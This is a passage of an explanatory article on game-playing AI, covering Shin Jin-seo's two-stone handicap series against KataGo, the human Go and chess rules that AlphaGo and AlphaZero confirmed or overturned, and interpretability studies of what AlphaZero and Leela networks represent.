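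KataGo opened the third game, on 21 July, differently. Shin had practised against this opening, but he thought for more than two minutes and chose a reply that would lead to a new position. He then built territory and avoided large battles. Segye Ilbo's *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다* quotes the commentator Park Jung-sang, who admired how Shin knowingly accepted a small loss in the upper right to keep the position simple. Shin won by 11.5 points after 221 moves and took the series 2–1.

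Shin told reporters that his victory didn't compare with the one game Lee Sedol won in 2016. According to The Korea Times, he also said of playing with two stones, "I still can't say with confidence that I can consistently beat KataGo."

### What the handicap match says about the gap

The margin in points measures the gap better than the match score does. Shin started each game about 18.5 points ahead on the engine's estimate, so KataGo gained about 18.5 points minus his final lead.

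| Game | Shin's lead at the start | Shin's lead at the end | KataGo's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (17 July) | 18.5 | −28.8 (estimate when he resigned) | 47.3 |
| 2 (19 July) | 18.5 | 4.5 | 14.0 |
| 3 (21 July) | 18.5 | 11.5 | 7.0 |

KataGo outplayed Shin in all three games, including the two he won. Without Shin's head start, these margins would have given KataGo a 3–0 win, though this is a rough calculation because both sides would have played differently in even games. Because Shin was ahead, he could give up a few points for a simpler position. He said this style would be unlikely to work from an even start, where he would have to fight and create complications (Kyunghyang Shinmun, *2분25초나 걸린 ‘신’의 첫수, 최강 카타고 허를 찔렀다···인간의 ‘자유의지’ AI의 완벽함 깨*).

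The estimates of Shin's winning chances support the same conclusion. He began every game with an estimated chance of about 99%. The engine that produces such an estimate learned by playing itself, so the figure describes how often a player of the engine's own strength would win from that position. Shin lost the first game. Before the second, he said that he had never beaten a similarly strong program in practice with two stones.

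Two stones is therefore a reasonable estimate of the gap between KataGo on this hardware and the best human player on good days, but it may be too low as a general figure. Three games are a very small sample, and a player with only a one-in-four chance in each would still win at least two of them about 16% of the time. Shin had also spent months studying this opponent, and KataGo had only 20 seconds a move. He noticed that KataGo doesn't take desperate risks when it is behind, whereas a strong human player giving a handicap might. Still, Shin's two wins make it hard to believe that a player of his strength would need six stones, which some analysts mentioned in The Korea Times thought might be necessary.

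Some headlines left out the handicap, including PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* and International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*. A reader who saw only these would probably conclude that the best human player had caught up with the machines. The headline of Son's report on the game Shin lost did mention the two stones.

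People have beaten KataGo in even games too, but they did it by exploiting a particular blind spot, so those wins are weak evidence of who plays better in ordinary positions.

### How much room is left above the engines?

Headroom usually means the gap between the best human performance and the best possible performance. The engines have closed part of that gap, but nobody can say how much remains because perfect play is unknown.

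In chess, draws probably limit what a better player could still gain. Silver and colleagues note a common belief that the game is a draw if both sides play perfectly. If so, even a perfect player can't beat an opponent who never makes a losing mistake. Stockfish avoided defeat in about 84% of its games against AlphaZero in 2018. If a perfect player won twice as often as AlphaZero did against that version of Stockfish, winning 31% of its games and drawing the rest, it would score 65.5%, a lead of only about 110 Elo points.

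Some of the people Doggers interviewed in 2017 saw more room for improvement. Vachier-Lagrave took AlphaZero's wins as a sign that chess is less "drawish" than players had thought. Romstad was sure that AlphaZero could have played better if DeepMind had put more work into it. These were first reactions to a surprising result, and neither man estimated how much improvement was possible. Fabiano Caruana, another of the grandmasters interviewed, doubted that further improvement would matter much to people. He argued that even a complete solution of chess wouldn't change the human game, because nobody could remember the variations.

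Go has no such limit. White receives extra points for moving second, normally including a half point, so one side always wins. Between two very strong players, a one-point mistake can decide the game. A program could therefore be only a few points short of perfect play and still lose most of its games to a perfect opponent.

Engine developers can look for a program's remaining errors by giving it more training or more time per move. AlphaGo Master won 60 out of 60 games against professionals but then lost 89–11 to a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days, so it must have been well short of perfect. In chess, AlphaZero's rating kept rising as Silver and colleagues gave it more time per move, so its quicker decisions left room for improvement. These comparisons give only a minimum for how much a program could still improve. If every version misjudges the same kind of position, none will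 exploit the others' mistake, and it won't affect their ratings.

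## Which human rules of thumb did they overturn?

Match scores show that the programs play better than the experts, but not which expert beliefs were wrong. To find that out, players have to compare individual rules of thumb with how the programs play. A rule is confirmed if a self-taught program also comes to follow it, refined if the program follows it only in some positions, and rejected if the program regularly does the opposite and wins.

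### Move 37

AlphaGo Lee's best-known break with a rule of thumb came in its second game against Lee Sedol, on 10 March 2016. On move 37, it played a shoulder hit on the fifth line from the edge of the board. A shoulder hit is a stone placed diagonally next to an opponent's stone, on the side facing the centre, to press it towards the edge.

In an interview reprinted in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprises from AI research, David Silver explains that Go players learn from a young age to play a shoulder hit on the third or fourth line. The usual reasoning is that the opponent gains territory along the edge in return, and a hit on the fifth line gives away an extra row.

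Some players suspected that the person placing AlphaGo's stones had made a mistake. Marc Lanctot, a DeepMind researcher who watched from London, recalls that the colleague explaining the game there paused, then said he wouldn't expect that move from a human. Lee Sedol had thought of AlphaGo as a machine that calculated probabilities, but Silver and colleagues quote him as saying, "when I saw this move I changed my mind". He called the program creative.

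After the match, Google announced that the move had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played by a human. Fan Hui told Google Arts & Culture that the number came from AlphaGo's own calculations. Its most likely source is the policy network, which DeepMind had first trained to predict expert moves, so it measures how unusual the move was by the standards of human games, not how good it was. About 325 points were still empty, so the average probability of a move was only about 1 in 325, and most of the very unlikely moves would have been bad.

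Humans can also find moves with an estimated probability of 1 in 10,000. Google gave the same estimate for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, three days later, and that move helped him win his only game of the match.

Whether Move 37 won the second game is less clear. Silver says it did, and Kyunghyang Shinmun reports that people first judged it a mistake and later saw that it had decided the game. But one of the two professionals quoted on that game in Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016), the official match log, thought Lee lost because of endgame mistakes he made when short of time. A single game can't settle the question, nor can it show that fifth-line shoulder hits are good in general, only that the rule has exceptions. According to Silver, players now consider the move a reasonable option.

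### Joseki that AlphaGo Zero found and dropped

AlphaGo Lee had learned from human games, so AlphaGo Zero, which had not, better shows what a program finds without them. Silver and colleagues tracked the corner sequences in its self-play games over three days of training and found five joseki that are common in professional play, including the small avalanche and the knight's move pincer.

The researchers also recorded which corner sequence the program played most often at each stage. After 10 hours, it preferred a weak corner move. One sequence it favoured for a time used the 1-1 point, the corner of the board, where a stone has only two liberties and surrounds nothing. After 47 hours, its most common sequence was the 3-3 invasion, which professionals also play. It later switched to a variation that professionals didn't know.

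In the interview, Silver makes the stronger claim that during its 40-day run AlphaGo Zero discovered all the joseki that people play, then discarded some of them in favor of its own. The published timeline covers only five human joseki and three days, so it can't establish that the program found them all. It does show that the program tried well-known human sequences before settling on something else, so it hadn't just overlooked them.

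AlphaGo Zero learned some parts of Go in a different order from people. It picked up opening play, life and death, endgame technique and the balance between influence and territory, but understood ladders only much later in training. Silver and colleagues call this surprising, since ladders are among the first things a human player learns.

The program's design may explain why ladders were harder for it to learn than for people. A person sees that a ladder repeats the same few moves and can follow the zigzag across the board in one go. AlphaGo Zero's search adds only one new position per simulation, and an untrained network doesn't favour the zigzag over hundreds of other continuations. The stone that decides the ladder may also be on the far side of the board, but each layer of the network combines information only from neighbouring points. The program's play did eventually match what people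 know about ladders.

### The early 3-3 invasion

The largest change in Go openings concerns the corner. Players often start with a stone on the 4-4 point, or star point, which is on the fourth line from both nearby edges. This stone has influence towards the centre but leaves the corner open, so the opponent can invade at the 3-3 point, diagonally underneath it, and form a group that can't be captured.

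Professionals knew this invasion well but thought it was bad early in the game. Resigning in Sente (2021), a Go strategy blog, explains the old view. The invader takes the corner and gets the next free move elsewhere, but the defender builds a solid wall that seals the invader in and makes it hard to achieve anything on that side of the board. Such a wall is very valuable early in the game, when most of the board is empty. DeepMind writes that players rejected the textbook sequence because "it gives too much influence".

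AlphaGo kept the invasion but left out the last four moves of the textbook sequence. In those moves, the invader bends around the defender's stones on the second line, the defender blocks, the invader connects, and the defender repairs the weak point in the wall. They make the invader's corner safer but also strengthen the defender's wall.

Without the last moves of the textbook sequence, the corner is slightly less secure and the wall still has weaknesses. DeepMind (2017) adds that the invader can wait, because the stones can be made safe either by escaping along the side or by finishing the sequence. If the defender prevents one, the invader can choose the other. The experts were therefore right that the textbook sequence gave away too much, but wrong to conclude that the invasion itself was premature.

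AlphaGo Master played an early 3-3 invasion in only two of its 60 online games against professionals. Michael Redmond, an American professional quoted by the American Go Association, said that even this was shocking. He counted about 40 early invasions in 50 games that AlphaGo played against itself, and said the program would invade whenever there was no urgent fighting elsewhere.

Top professionals soon copied the idea. Another article from the American Go Association reports that they were invading as early as Black's third move, and that Ke Jie had done so in several games. A year earlier, the article adds, any strong player would have laughed at a weaker one who tried it. The early invasion is now an ordinary choice alongside the older ways of approaching a corner stone.

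Some players wondered whether playing on the 4-4 point was a mistake, since it invites an early 3-3 invasion. The European Go Federation's *A new perspective on the star point and the implications thereof* concluded that it was too early to discard the 4-4 point. An early 3-3 invasion is a response to a stone on the 4-4 point, so the many invasions in professional games show that players kept using it.

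Knotwilg (2019), in *The AI revolution and the 3-3 opening point*, points out that the engines often invade at the 3-3 point but don't play there first in an empty corner. A simple explanation is that an invasion takes territory that the opponent's 4-4 stone might have helped to enclose. An empty corner has no such stone to undermine, and a low stone on the 3-3 point has little influence over the rest of the board.

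### What AlphaZero kept and changed in chess

AlphaZero rediscovered a lot of human opening theory. In the 2017 preprint, Silver and colleagues looked at the 12 openings that people had played more than 100,000 times in an online database. AlphaZero found all 12 on its own and played them frequently during training. It also beat Stockfish in a 100-game match from each one, so its success didn't depend on choosing the opening.

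Ten sample games in the preprint suggest what AlphaZero preferred by the end of training. It played White in eight of them, opening with the queen's pawn six times and a knight twice. It never opened with the king's pawn, the other classic human choice. In both games as Black, it answered the king's pawn with the Berlin Defence, a long-established human opening. The researchers selected these games as examples, so the sample doesn't show how often AlphaZero made each choice.

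AlphaZero's play after the opening attracted more attention. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan, a Women's International Master, analysed thousands of its games for their book *Game Changer* (2019). They emphasise three habits:

- AlphaZero gives up material early for advantages that may take a long time to pay off.
- It advances its rook's pawn, the pawn at the edge of the board, towards the opponent's king.
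- It keeps its own pieces mobile while restricting the opponent's.

In all eight sample games it played as White, AlphaZero advanced the rook's pawn on the right edge of the board (the h-pawn) to at least the fourth row from its own side, and in three of them the pawn reached the sixth. Beginners usually learn to leave the pawns in front of their castled king on their starting squares.

The third sample game shows how such a pawn can restrict the opponent. AlphaZero's pawn reached h6 on move 42, next to Stockfish's castled king. Three moves later, Stockfish's queen retreated to the corner square h8. After AlphaZero put a rook on f6, the queen had only two legal moves. It could go to g7, where the pawn would capture it, or take the protected rook. Stockfish left the queen in the corner until move 56, then gave it up for the rook.

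### A sacrifice, move by move

The last sample game contains a sacrifice that took 20 moves to produce an advantage. AlphaZero played White. The table shows material in the usual piece values.

| Move | What happened | Stockfish's material lead |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | AlphaZero recaptured a knight, leaving Stockfish a pawn ahead. | 1 |
| 18 | Stockfish advanced a pawn to g5, cutting off the bishop that protected AlphaZero's knight on h6. | 1 |
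| 19 | AlphaZero ignored the threat and moved a rook to an open column. Stockfish's king took the knight. | 4 |
| 20 | AlphaZero attacked the g5 pawn by advancing its rook's pawn to h4. | 4 |
| 30 | Stockfish's queen took a pawn on a2, far from its king. | 5 |
| 36 | Stockfish moved its remaining knight for the first time. | 5 |
| 38–39 | The players exchanged queens, and AlphaZero won a rook that had never moved. | 0 |

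After move 19, Stockfish's king stood on h6, and two of the three pawns that had sheltered it were behind it. The pawn on g5 shielded the king from AlphaZero's bishop, so it couldn't legally capture the pawn on h4. AlphaZero used the exposed king to gain time, first with the pawn advance and later with checks.

Stockfish was a knight ahead in material, but it had a knight and a rook still on their starting squares, where they took no part in the defence. The material count gives these pieces the same value as active ones. By move 39, AlphaZero had a rook and three pawns against a knight and five pawns, which is 8 points each, and it went on to win.

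The game doesn't prove that the sacrifice was sound, because Stockfish, playing under the disputed conditions of the 2017 match, may have missed a better defence. The game also doesn't refute the piece values, which describe what a piece is usually worth, but it shows that they leave out how a piece's worth depends on the position.

Human players were already making long-term sacrifices before AlphaZero. Silver and colleagues quote the former world champion Garry Kasparov, who recognised a dynamic style "much like my own". Sadler compared AlphaZero's games to "the secret notebooks of some great player from the past". He saw a sharper contrast with traditional engines, which he said can play aimlessly when there is no concrete solution to calculate. AlphaZero's style therefore challenged the assumptions built into earlier chess programs at least as much as those of grandmasters.

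### The king in the centre

In shogi, players normally move the king towards one side and build a defensive formation around it. The centre is dangerous because attacks can come from both sides and the opponent can drop captured pieces nearby.

In shogi, AlphaZero sometimes moved its king to the center of the board. Yoshiharu Habu, who has held all seven major shogi titles, said that this goes against shogi theory and looks perilous to a human, but that AlphaZero "remains in control of the board". He took its play as a sign of new possibilities in the game.

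Habu's opinion deserves serious consideration, but there is little evidence that the king move itself was good. AlphaZero won more than 90% of its games against Elmo, and it could have won many of them despite the risk to its king. A program that calculates accurately may also survive in positions where a person would lose, so human players could still be right to keep their kings away from the centre.

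### Is a new move better, or only different?

An unusual move by a strong program may still be a mistake. According to the match log, one of AlphaGo's early moves in its fifth game against Lee looked like a mistake but could have been creative and effective. The commentators had no stronger player to ask which it was. A participant in the online discussion *what was so great about move 37* makes the same point about that move, saying that the experts' rules no longer worked and nobody present could correct them.

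One way to compare two moves is to have a strong program play many games from each and count the wins, but the differences are often small. If one joseki wins 50% of games and another wins 51%, a tester would need about 20,000 games with each for the difference to be twice its standard error. Programs can play that many games and people can't, which is one reason experts could be wrong about a joseki for centuries.

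An engine's estimate of the winning chances is quicker to get, but it includes any errors the engine has learned and applies to players of the engine's strength. Knotwilg used Leela Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaGo Zero's method, to evaluate an empty board with 7.5 extra points for White. It gave Black a 43% chance of winning. Those extra points matter much less between two beginners, who may lose dozens of points in one fight. Similarly, a joseki that lowers a player's winning chances by two percentage points against an engine may make no difference to an amateur.

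Agreement between separately trained programs is better evidence. AlphaGo Master started from human games, while AlphaGo Zero and Leela Zero did not, yet all three came to use the 3-3 invasion. The move is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one training run. But all three programs use the same kind of search and similar networks, so they could all make the same mistake. Agreement from a program built very differently would be stronger evidence.

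Later human results don't clearly show that the new moves are better. *PGD* (2022), a large dataset of professional Go games, shows that professionals' opening moves agreed with AI choices much more often after 2016, and that their average loss per move fell. But an engine calculated those losses, so players who copy an engine will score better on its scale even if it is wrong. Wins between professionals don't settle the question either, because both players have usually studied the same new moves.

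The timing of the change at least suggests that players weren't just copying a famous program. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) found that the gap between human and AI decisions in the opening narrowed only slightly after AlphaGo's games appeared, but much more once players had open-source engines, which let them test their own replies.

Some of the new ideas didn't last. In *Has AI taught us anything new recently?*, a discussion on an online Go forum, a player recalls learning a version of the 3-3 invasion with a long extension on the third line, then hearing that people no longer played it. Another replies that it came from AlphaGo Master and that a later sequence replaced it. These are players' recollections, but a similar change occurred during AlphaGo Zero's training, when the joseki it favoured at 47 hours fell out of favour before the three-day run ended.

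Such reversals have probably become less common in the opening. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) reports that professional openings changed fastest soon after AlphaGo and then stabilised. This could mean that players have found the best moves, or only that current engines agree with one another.

### How much of human theory survived?

The rules fall into these groups, though the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

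| Human rule or belief | Result | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A ladder works only if its path is clear | Confirmed | Strong: it follows from the rules, and AlphaGo Zero learned it by itself |
| The most common chess openings are playable | Confirmed | Strong: AlphaZero found them and beat Stockfish from all 12 |
| King safety and pawn structure matter in chess | Confirmed | Strong: both emerged in AlphaZero's self-play |
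| Shoulder hits belong on the third or fourth line | Refined | Moderate: one famous exception, which players now accept |
| Material is a good measure of who is ahead in chess | Refined | Moderate: many successful sacrifices, mostly against one opponent |
| A 3-3 invasion is bad early in the game | Rejected | Strong: several programs and top professionals play it |
| Certain joseki are the best choice for both sides | Partly rejected | Mixed: programs changed their preferences during training |
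| A shogi king should stay out of the centre | Undecided | Weak: AlphaZero's wins and the opinion of one great player |

Silver and colleagues' Go results also give a rough measure of the overlap. After three days of self-play, the first choice of AlphaGo Zero's network matched the professional's move in 49.0% of positions, not far behind the network trained on human games. The larger and much stronger network, trained for 40 days, matched it in 51.3%. The program's first choices did not move further from those of professionals as it improved.

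This measure is limited because many positions have one obvious move, such as saving a group from capture, so some agreement is inevitable. It also counts every move equally, although a single change can affect a whole game. The four moves that AlphaGo left out of the 3-3 invasion are a tiny fraction of a game that may last more than 200, but leaving them out turned an opening mistake into a standard option.

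## Do the networks hold concepts, or only calculate?

A program could find a good sacrifice by examining millions of continuations until one turns out well. It could also represent what makes the sacrifice good, such as the opponent's exposed king, and examine only the continuations where that matters. Match results can't show which method a program uses. If it wins only because it examines more positions, its wins are weak evidence of understanding as grasp.

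### How much of the strength comes from search?

In the chess matches reported by Silver and colleagues in 2018, AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 60 million. AlphaZero still won, so it must have chosen better positions to examine, judged them better, or both.

The number of positions is a poor measure of calculation, though. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* gives the dimensions of the network, which imply about 1.5 billion multiplications for every position it evaluates. Stockfish's handwritten evaluation needed a tiny fraction of that. AlphaZero also examined 3.6 million positions a minute, far more than any person could. The figures show that AlphaZero didn't win by examining more positions than its opponent, but they don't show whether its arithmetic amounts to concepts.

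Removing the search is a more direct test. Without it, AlphaGo Zero's rating fell from 5,185 to 3,055, just below AlphaGo Fan's. The network alone therefore probably played at a professional level while choosing each move from a single evaluation of the board, which is good evidence that it had learned a lot about Go. But AlphaGo Lee would score about 98% against the network alone, so AlphaGo Zero's superhuman play depended on the search as well.

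Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) made a similar comparison in chess in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. They work at DeepMind and had access to a 2020 version of AlphaZero, which they entered in a tournament with Stockfish, Leela Chess Zero (the open-source program modelled on AlphaZero) and their own network.

| Player | How it chose a move | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
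|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Policy only | 1,777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero | Value of the position after each legal move | 1,992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero | Search with 400 simulations | 2,470 | 95.6% |
| Leela | Policy only | 2,292 | 88.6% |
| Leela | Value of the position after each legal move | 2,418 | 95.9% |
| Leela | Search with 400 simulations | 2,858 | 99.6% |
| Ruoss and colleagues' largest network | Estimated value of each legal move | 2,299 | 95.4% |
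| Stockfish 16 | Search for 1.5 seconds | 2,935 | 100% |

Search helped both AlphaZero and Leela, but a better network could replace much of it. Leela's value network, searching only one move ahead, came within about 50 rating points of AlphaZero when AlphaZero used 400 simulations.

Ruoss and colleagues built a network with 270 million adjustable numbers and no tree search. They trained it on positions from 10 million online games between people, using Stockfish to estimate the winning chances after every legal move in each position. This produced about 15 billion examples. During play, the network estimates the value of each legal move and chooses the move with the highest estimate.

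This network reached a blitz rating of 2,895 against people on the chess site Lichess, which is grandmaster level there. It couldn't have done this by memorising positions, because almost every game soon reaches a position that isn't in the training data. Only 1.33% of the starting positions in the 10,000 test puzzles had appeared in training.

Its rating against other programs on Lichess was only 2,299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three possible reasons: people resign lost games while programs play on, people and programs rarely play each other, and programs punish tactical mistakes more severely. Chess masters who analysed the games found that most of the losses to programs were each due to a single tactical blunder.

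The network also had trouble finishing games it was winning. Its training data gave every forced checkmate the same value of 100%, so it might start a five-move checkmate, then switch to a different plan on the next move. Ruoss and colleagues fixed this by letting Stockfish choose among the top five moves when all of them looked almost certain to win. The network therefore played most, but not all, of the game without search.

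Even when these networks play without search, they were trained on its results. Stockfish would have needed 8,864 days on a single processor to produce the training data for one of them, and AlphaZero's policy learned to predict the results of its own searches. The networks may therefore have compressed the results of much calculation into a quick judgement. Researchers have to examine the networks' internal workings to find out whether that judgement involves anything like a human concept.

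### Reading concepts from AlphaZero

For each chess position, every one of the 20 layers in AlphaZero's network produces 16,384 numbers, known as its activity. A probe is a simple model that tries to calculate a human concept, such as king safety, from these numbers:

estimated concept = w·z + b

Here z is the layer's activity, w is a list of weights, and b is a constant. Researchers choose w and b using positions where they already know the concept's value, then test the probe on new positions. They keep the probe simple because a more powerful model might compute the concept on its own instead of detecting it in the network.

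*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* applied this method to AlphaZero's chess network, at every layer and at many stages of training. The test positions came from games between people. Many of the concepts came from Stockfish 8, whose handwritten evaluation scores features such as king safety, mobility and threats separately. The researchers added 116 concepts of their own, including pins and details of pawn structure.

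They scored the probes for numerical concepts with this formula:

r² = 1 − (the probe's total squared error)/(the total squared error from always guessing the average)

A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe no better than guessing the average scores 0. A score of 0.75 means the probe's squared errors are a quarter as large as those from guessing the average. For yes-or-no concepts, the researchers used a similar scale on which random guessing scores 0.

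The network receives the location of every piece, so its input already contains the information needed for each concept. A probe can show whether the network has turned this information into a form that a simple formula can use. As checks, the researchers also applied probes to the raw input and tried to predict random numbers in place of a concept.

| Concept | How well the probes could read it | Where in the trained network |
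|---|---|---|
| Stockfish's overall score for the position | Well (r² above 0.75) | After 10 layers |
| Whether the player can capture the opponent's queen | Well | Improves over the early layers |
| Whether the opponent threatens checkmate on the next move | Well | Improves throughout the network |
| Stockfish's combined score for threats | Less well | Peaks early, then drops sharply |
| Number of pawns on the same colour of square as a bishop | Poorly | Low even at its peak |

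The mate threat depends on a move that the opponent hasn't made yet, so to represent it, the network has to compute at least one possible reply without help from the tree search.

Most of the concepts that the probes read poorly involve pawns, but AlphaZero may still have them. The researchers restricted each probe to a small share of the network's activity, and information about pawns may be spread over more of the board because there are more pawns than any other type of piece. When the probes can no longer find information in later layers, the network may have finished using it or may have stored it in a form that a simple probe can't read.

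AlphaZero learned many of these concepts in a short period. Probe accuracy for many of them began to rise at around step 32,000 of a million training steps. The researchers also tried to predict AlphaZero's value output from a few human concepts. Material became a useful predictor at about step 16,000, and king safety, threats and mobility became useful from step 32,000.

By 128,000 training steps, AlphaZero's average value for each piece was close to the traditional one. Its famous sacrifices are therefore exceptions for particular positions, not a sign that its general piece values differ from those people use.

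The former world champion Vladimir Kramnik came to similar conclusions by studying games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training, before he had seen any of the probe results. He thought that the version at 16,000 training steps had only a crude sense of material, that the version at 32,000 had a solid one, and that the main improvement by 64,000 was in king safety. This agreement makes it less likely that the probes detected patterns unrelated to AlphaZero's play.

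In 12 of the positions with the largest errors, the probe for Stockfish's overall score rated White's position much more highly than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. AlphaZero's network apparently accounts for such captures, whereas Stockfish's handwritten evaluation doesn't need to, because its search will find them on the next move.

Probes can only find concepts that researchers think to look for. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* instead searched AlphaZero's activity for concepts that people had not named.

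### Does the network use what a probe can read?

A probe may also detect information that the network never uses to choose a move, or detect a different concept from the intended one. For example, a king is usually safer after the players have exchanged queens, so a probe for king safety might instead be detecting whether the queens are still on the board. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* acknowledges that its probes show correlation, not that the network uses the information.

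To test whether a network uses a piece of information, researchers can change the activity that seems to carry it and see whether the output changes. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) did this with Leela's policy network, not AlphaZero's, to find out whether it considers future moves even without tree search.

Leela's network is a transformer, the type of network used in modern language models. It keeps a separate set of numbers for each of the 64 squares and passes information between squares through a mechanism called attention.

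The researchers used about 22,500 chess puzzles that Leela solved but a weaker version of it did not. In one, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a pawn captures it, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If Leela looks ahead, its choice of the knight move should depend on information about h4, where the rook will land two moves later.

The experiment had four steps:

1. Change one detail of the board, such as adding or removing a piece, so that Leela's preferred move changes but the weaker network's output hardly does.
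2. Run Leela on both the original board and the changed board.
3. Run it on the original board again, but replace the activity for one square in one layer with the activity from the changed board.
4. Measure how much less likely Leela becomes to choose the correct move.

Replacing the activity for the square of the player's follow-up move had a large effect. In layer 10, the average effect was enough to reduce a 50% probability for the correct first move to 13%. The largest effect from any square not directly involved would, on average, reduce a 50% probability only to about 37%.

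They also found one attention link that often carries information from the square of the follow-up move back to the square of the first move. The network has about 1.5 million such links for each position, and cutting just this one would reduce a 50% probability to 18% or less in more than a tenth of the puzzles.

A probe identified the follow-up move with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a copy of the network with random weights, so the trained network must have supplied most of the information.

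Together, these results are strong evidence that Leela's network sometimes looks ahead and uses what it finds. But they come from difficult puzzles that it solved, many of which involve sacrifices. Jenner and colleagues don't claim that it looks ahead in every position, and they didn't test whether it compares several lines of play. Cruz (2025) extended the work in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* and found evidence that the network does consider more than one line. It could also process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, but this varied a lot from position to position.

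Look-ahead is a form of calculation, so good play without a tree search doesn't prove that a network relies on concepts alone. But a network with 15 layers can't work through millions of continuations one by one. It has to be selective, and Leela's network seems to have learned which future moves matter.

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that Leela's network can also work out the right move and then discard it. They developed a way to read the network's top-ranked move after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer ranked the correct move first, but the final output was a different move. About 87% of these puzzles involved a sacrifice, and the network usually replaced the winning move with a quiet one.

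The look-ahead mechanism was still working in the puzzles the network got wrong. The researchers suspected that the last few layers favoured safe moves too strongly, so they adjusted the network's activity to give the opponent's threats less weight. The network then solved 71.7% of these puzzles. Random adjustments helped much less.

This experiment goes further than a probe because it changes activity related to a human concept, and the network's moves change as expected. However, it doesn't isolate the concept perfectly. When the same adjustment was made on a separate set of puzzles, the network also solved about a third of those that no layer had solved before, so the adjustment must do more than stop the last layers from discarding a correct answer.

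Leela's preference for safety resembles a human rule of thumb because it usually helps, but the network also applies it where it fails. The last three layers raise the network's tournament rating from 1,117 to 2,268, so they are useful overall. In the puzzles where these layers cause a mistake, a tree search almost always finds the right move, so calculation corrects the network's general judgement.

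### What happens when the board changes?

Researchers can also test a network's understanding by changing the position. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a small example from a newer network by Leela's developers. White has a rook on b3 and a pawn on b2, and the network advances a black pawn to b4 to trap the rook. When the pawn on b2 is missing, the network no longer tries this, presumably because the rook can escape.

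The network responds correctly to a change of one pawn, but this is a single example chosen by its developers.

Chess960 is a much larger change. It has the same pieces and almost the same rules as ordinary chess, but the pieces behind the pawns start in a shuffled order, so memorised openings are of little use. General ideas such as controlling the centre still apply.

Ruoss and colleagues tested a small version of their network, with 9 million adjustable numbers, on Chess960. Its Lichess rating against other programs fell from 2,054 in ordinary chess to 1,539. They concluded that the shuffled positions were too different from the ones it had trained on. They didn't report a Chess960 rating for the 270-million version that played at grandmaster level.

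In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues measured how well probes could read concepts from that larger network, not how well it played. Strong players helped them assemble 240 Chess960 positions, 40 for each of six concepts. The researchers trained the probes on ordinary chess positions and tested them on both ordinary and Chess960 positions.

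The most accurate of the three methods was to look for a concept vector, a direction in the network's activity along which positions with the concept score higher than positions without it. A random direction would rank them correctly about half the time.

| Concept | Ordinary chess | Chess960 | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight outposts (secure advanced squares for a knight) | 83.6% | 72.4% | 11.2 |
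| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 74.6% | 11.1 |
| Advancing the f, g or h pawns | 84.6% | 75.8% | 8.8 |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.3% | 7.1 |
| Advancing the a, b or c pawns | 83.3% | 76.5% | 6.8 |
| Control of the centre | 77.2% | 72.9% | 4.3 |

Lomasov and colleagues describe the fall as 10–20% and conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns instead of abstract understanding. But their results across all three methods show falls of about 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points, and only 4 of the 18 are larger than 10.

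The probes lost accuracy for every concept with every method, so the drop is probably real. But there were only 40 Chess960 examples of each concept, and the ordinary positions came from a different collection, so some of the difference may come from how people chose and labelled the positions. The concept vectors were still right more than 70% of the time, which suggests that the network represents these ideas in a way that partly carries over to unfamiliar positions.

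The researchers also found that human concepts became harder to read in the network's deeper layers, which they describe as increasingly "alien". AlphaZero's network showed a similar decline for some concepts, but the researchers in that case suggested that earlier layers might already have used the information. The last layers produce an evaluation of a move, and this may no longer require a separate record of every idea behind it.

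The small network's loss of more than 500 rating points is more direct evidence of a weak grasp, because it reflects the quality of the network's moves. But some of the loss could come from missing opening knowledge, which would also affect a human player. A fairer test would start from Chess960 middlegames, where openings matter less, and compare how much the network and people of similar strength get worse. It would also need to include AlphaZero or Leela, since both Chess960 studies used networks trained on Stockfish's evaluations, not through self-play.

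## Can people learn what the machines know?

In 1988 Donald Michie, a British pioneer of artificial intelligence, proposed a scale for learning programs that takes into account what people can learn from them. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes its three levels:

- A weak learner gets better at its task by learning from data.
- A strong learner also expresses what it has learned in an explicit symbolic form, such as a set of written rules.
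- An ultra-strong learner also communicates what it has learned to people, who can then use it themselves.

Researchers can test for the ultra-strong level by measuring how well people do a task, showing them what the machine has learned, and measuring again.

On this scale, AlphaGo reached only the weak level. It beat the best players but couldn't state what it had learned, let alone teach it. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero have the same limitation, since their networks output only move probabilities and an estimate of the game's outcome.

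Other programs have reached the ultra-strong level, though on much simpler tasks. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* credits Muggleton and colleagues with the first experimental demonstration. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Lun Ai, 2020) then compared people who learned simple two-player games alone with people who also received a theory of the game, which a program had learned and written in symbols. Compared with those who learned alone, people did significantly better when the theory was within the "cognitive window", roughly what a person can take in and apply. They did significantly worse when it was outside that window, so a machine's explanation can be harmful even if the machine plays well.

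### Searching AlphaZero for new ideas

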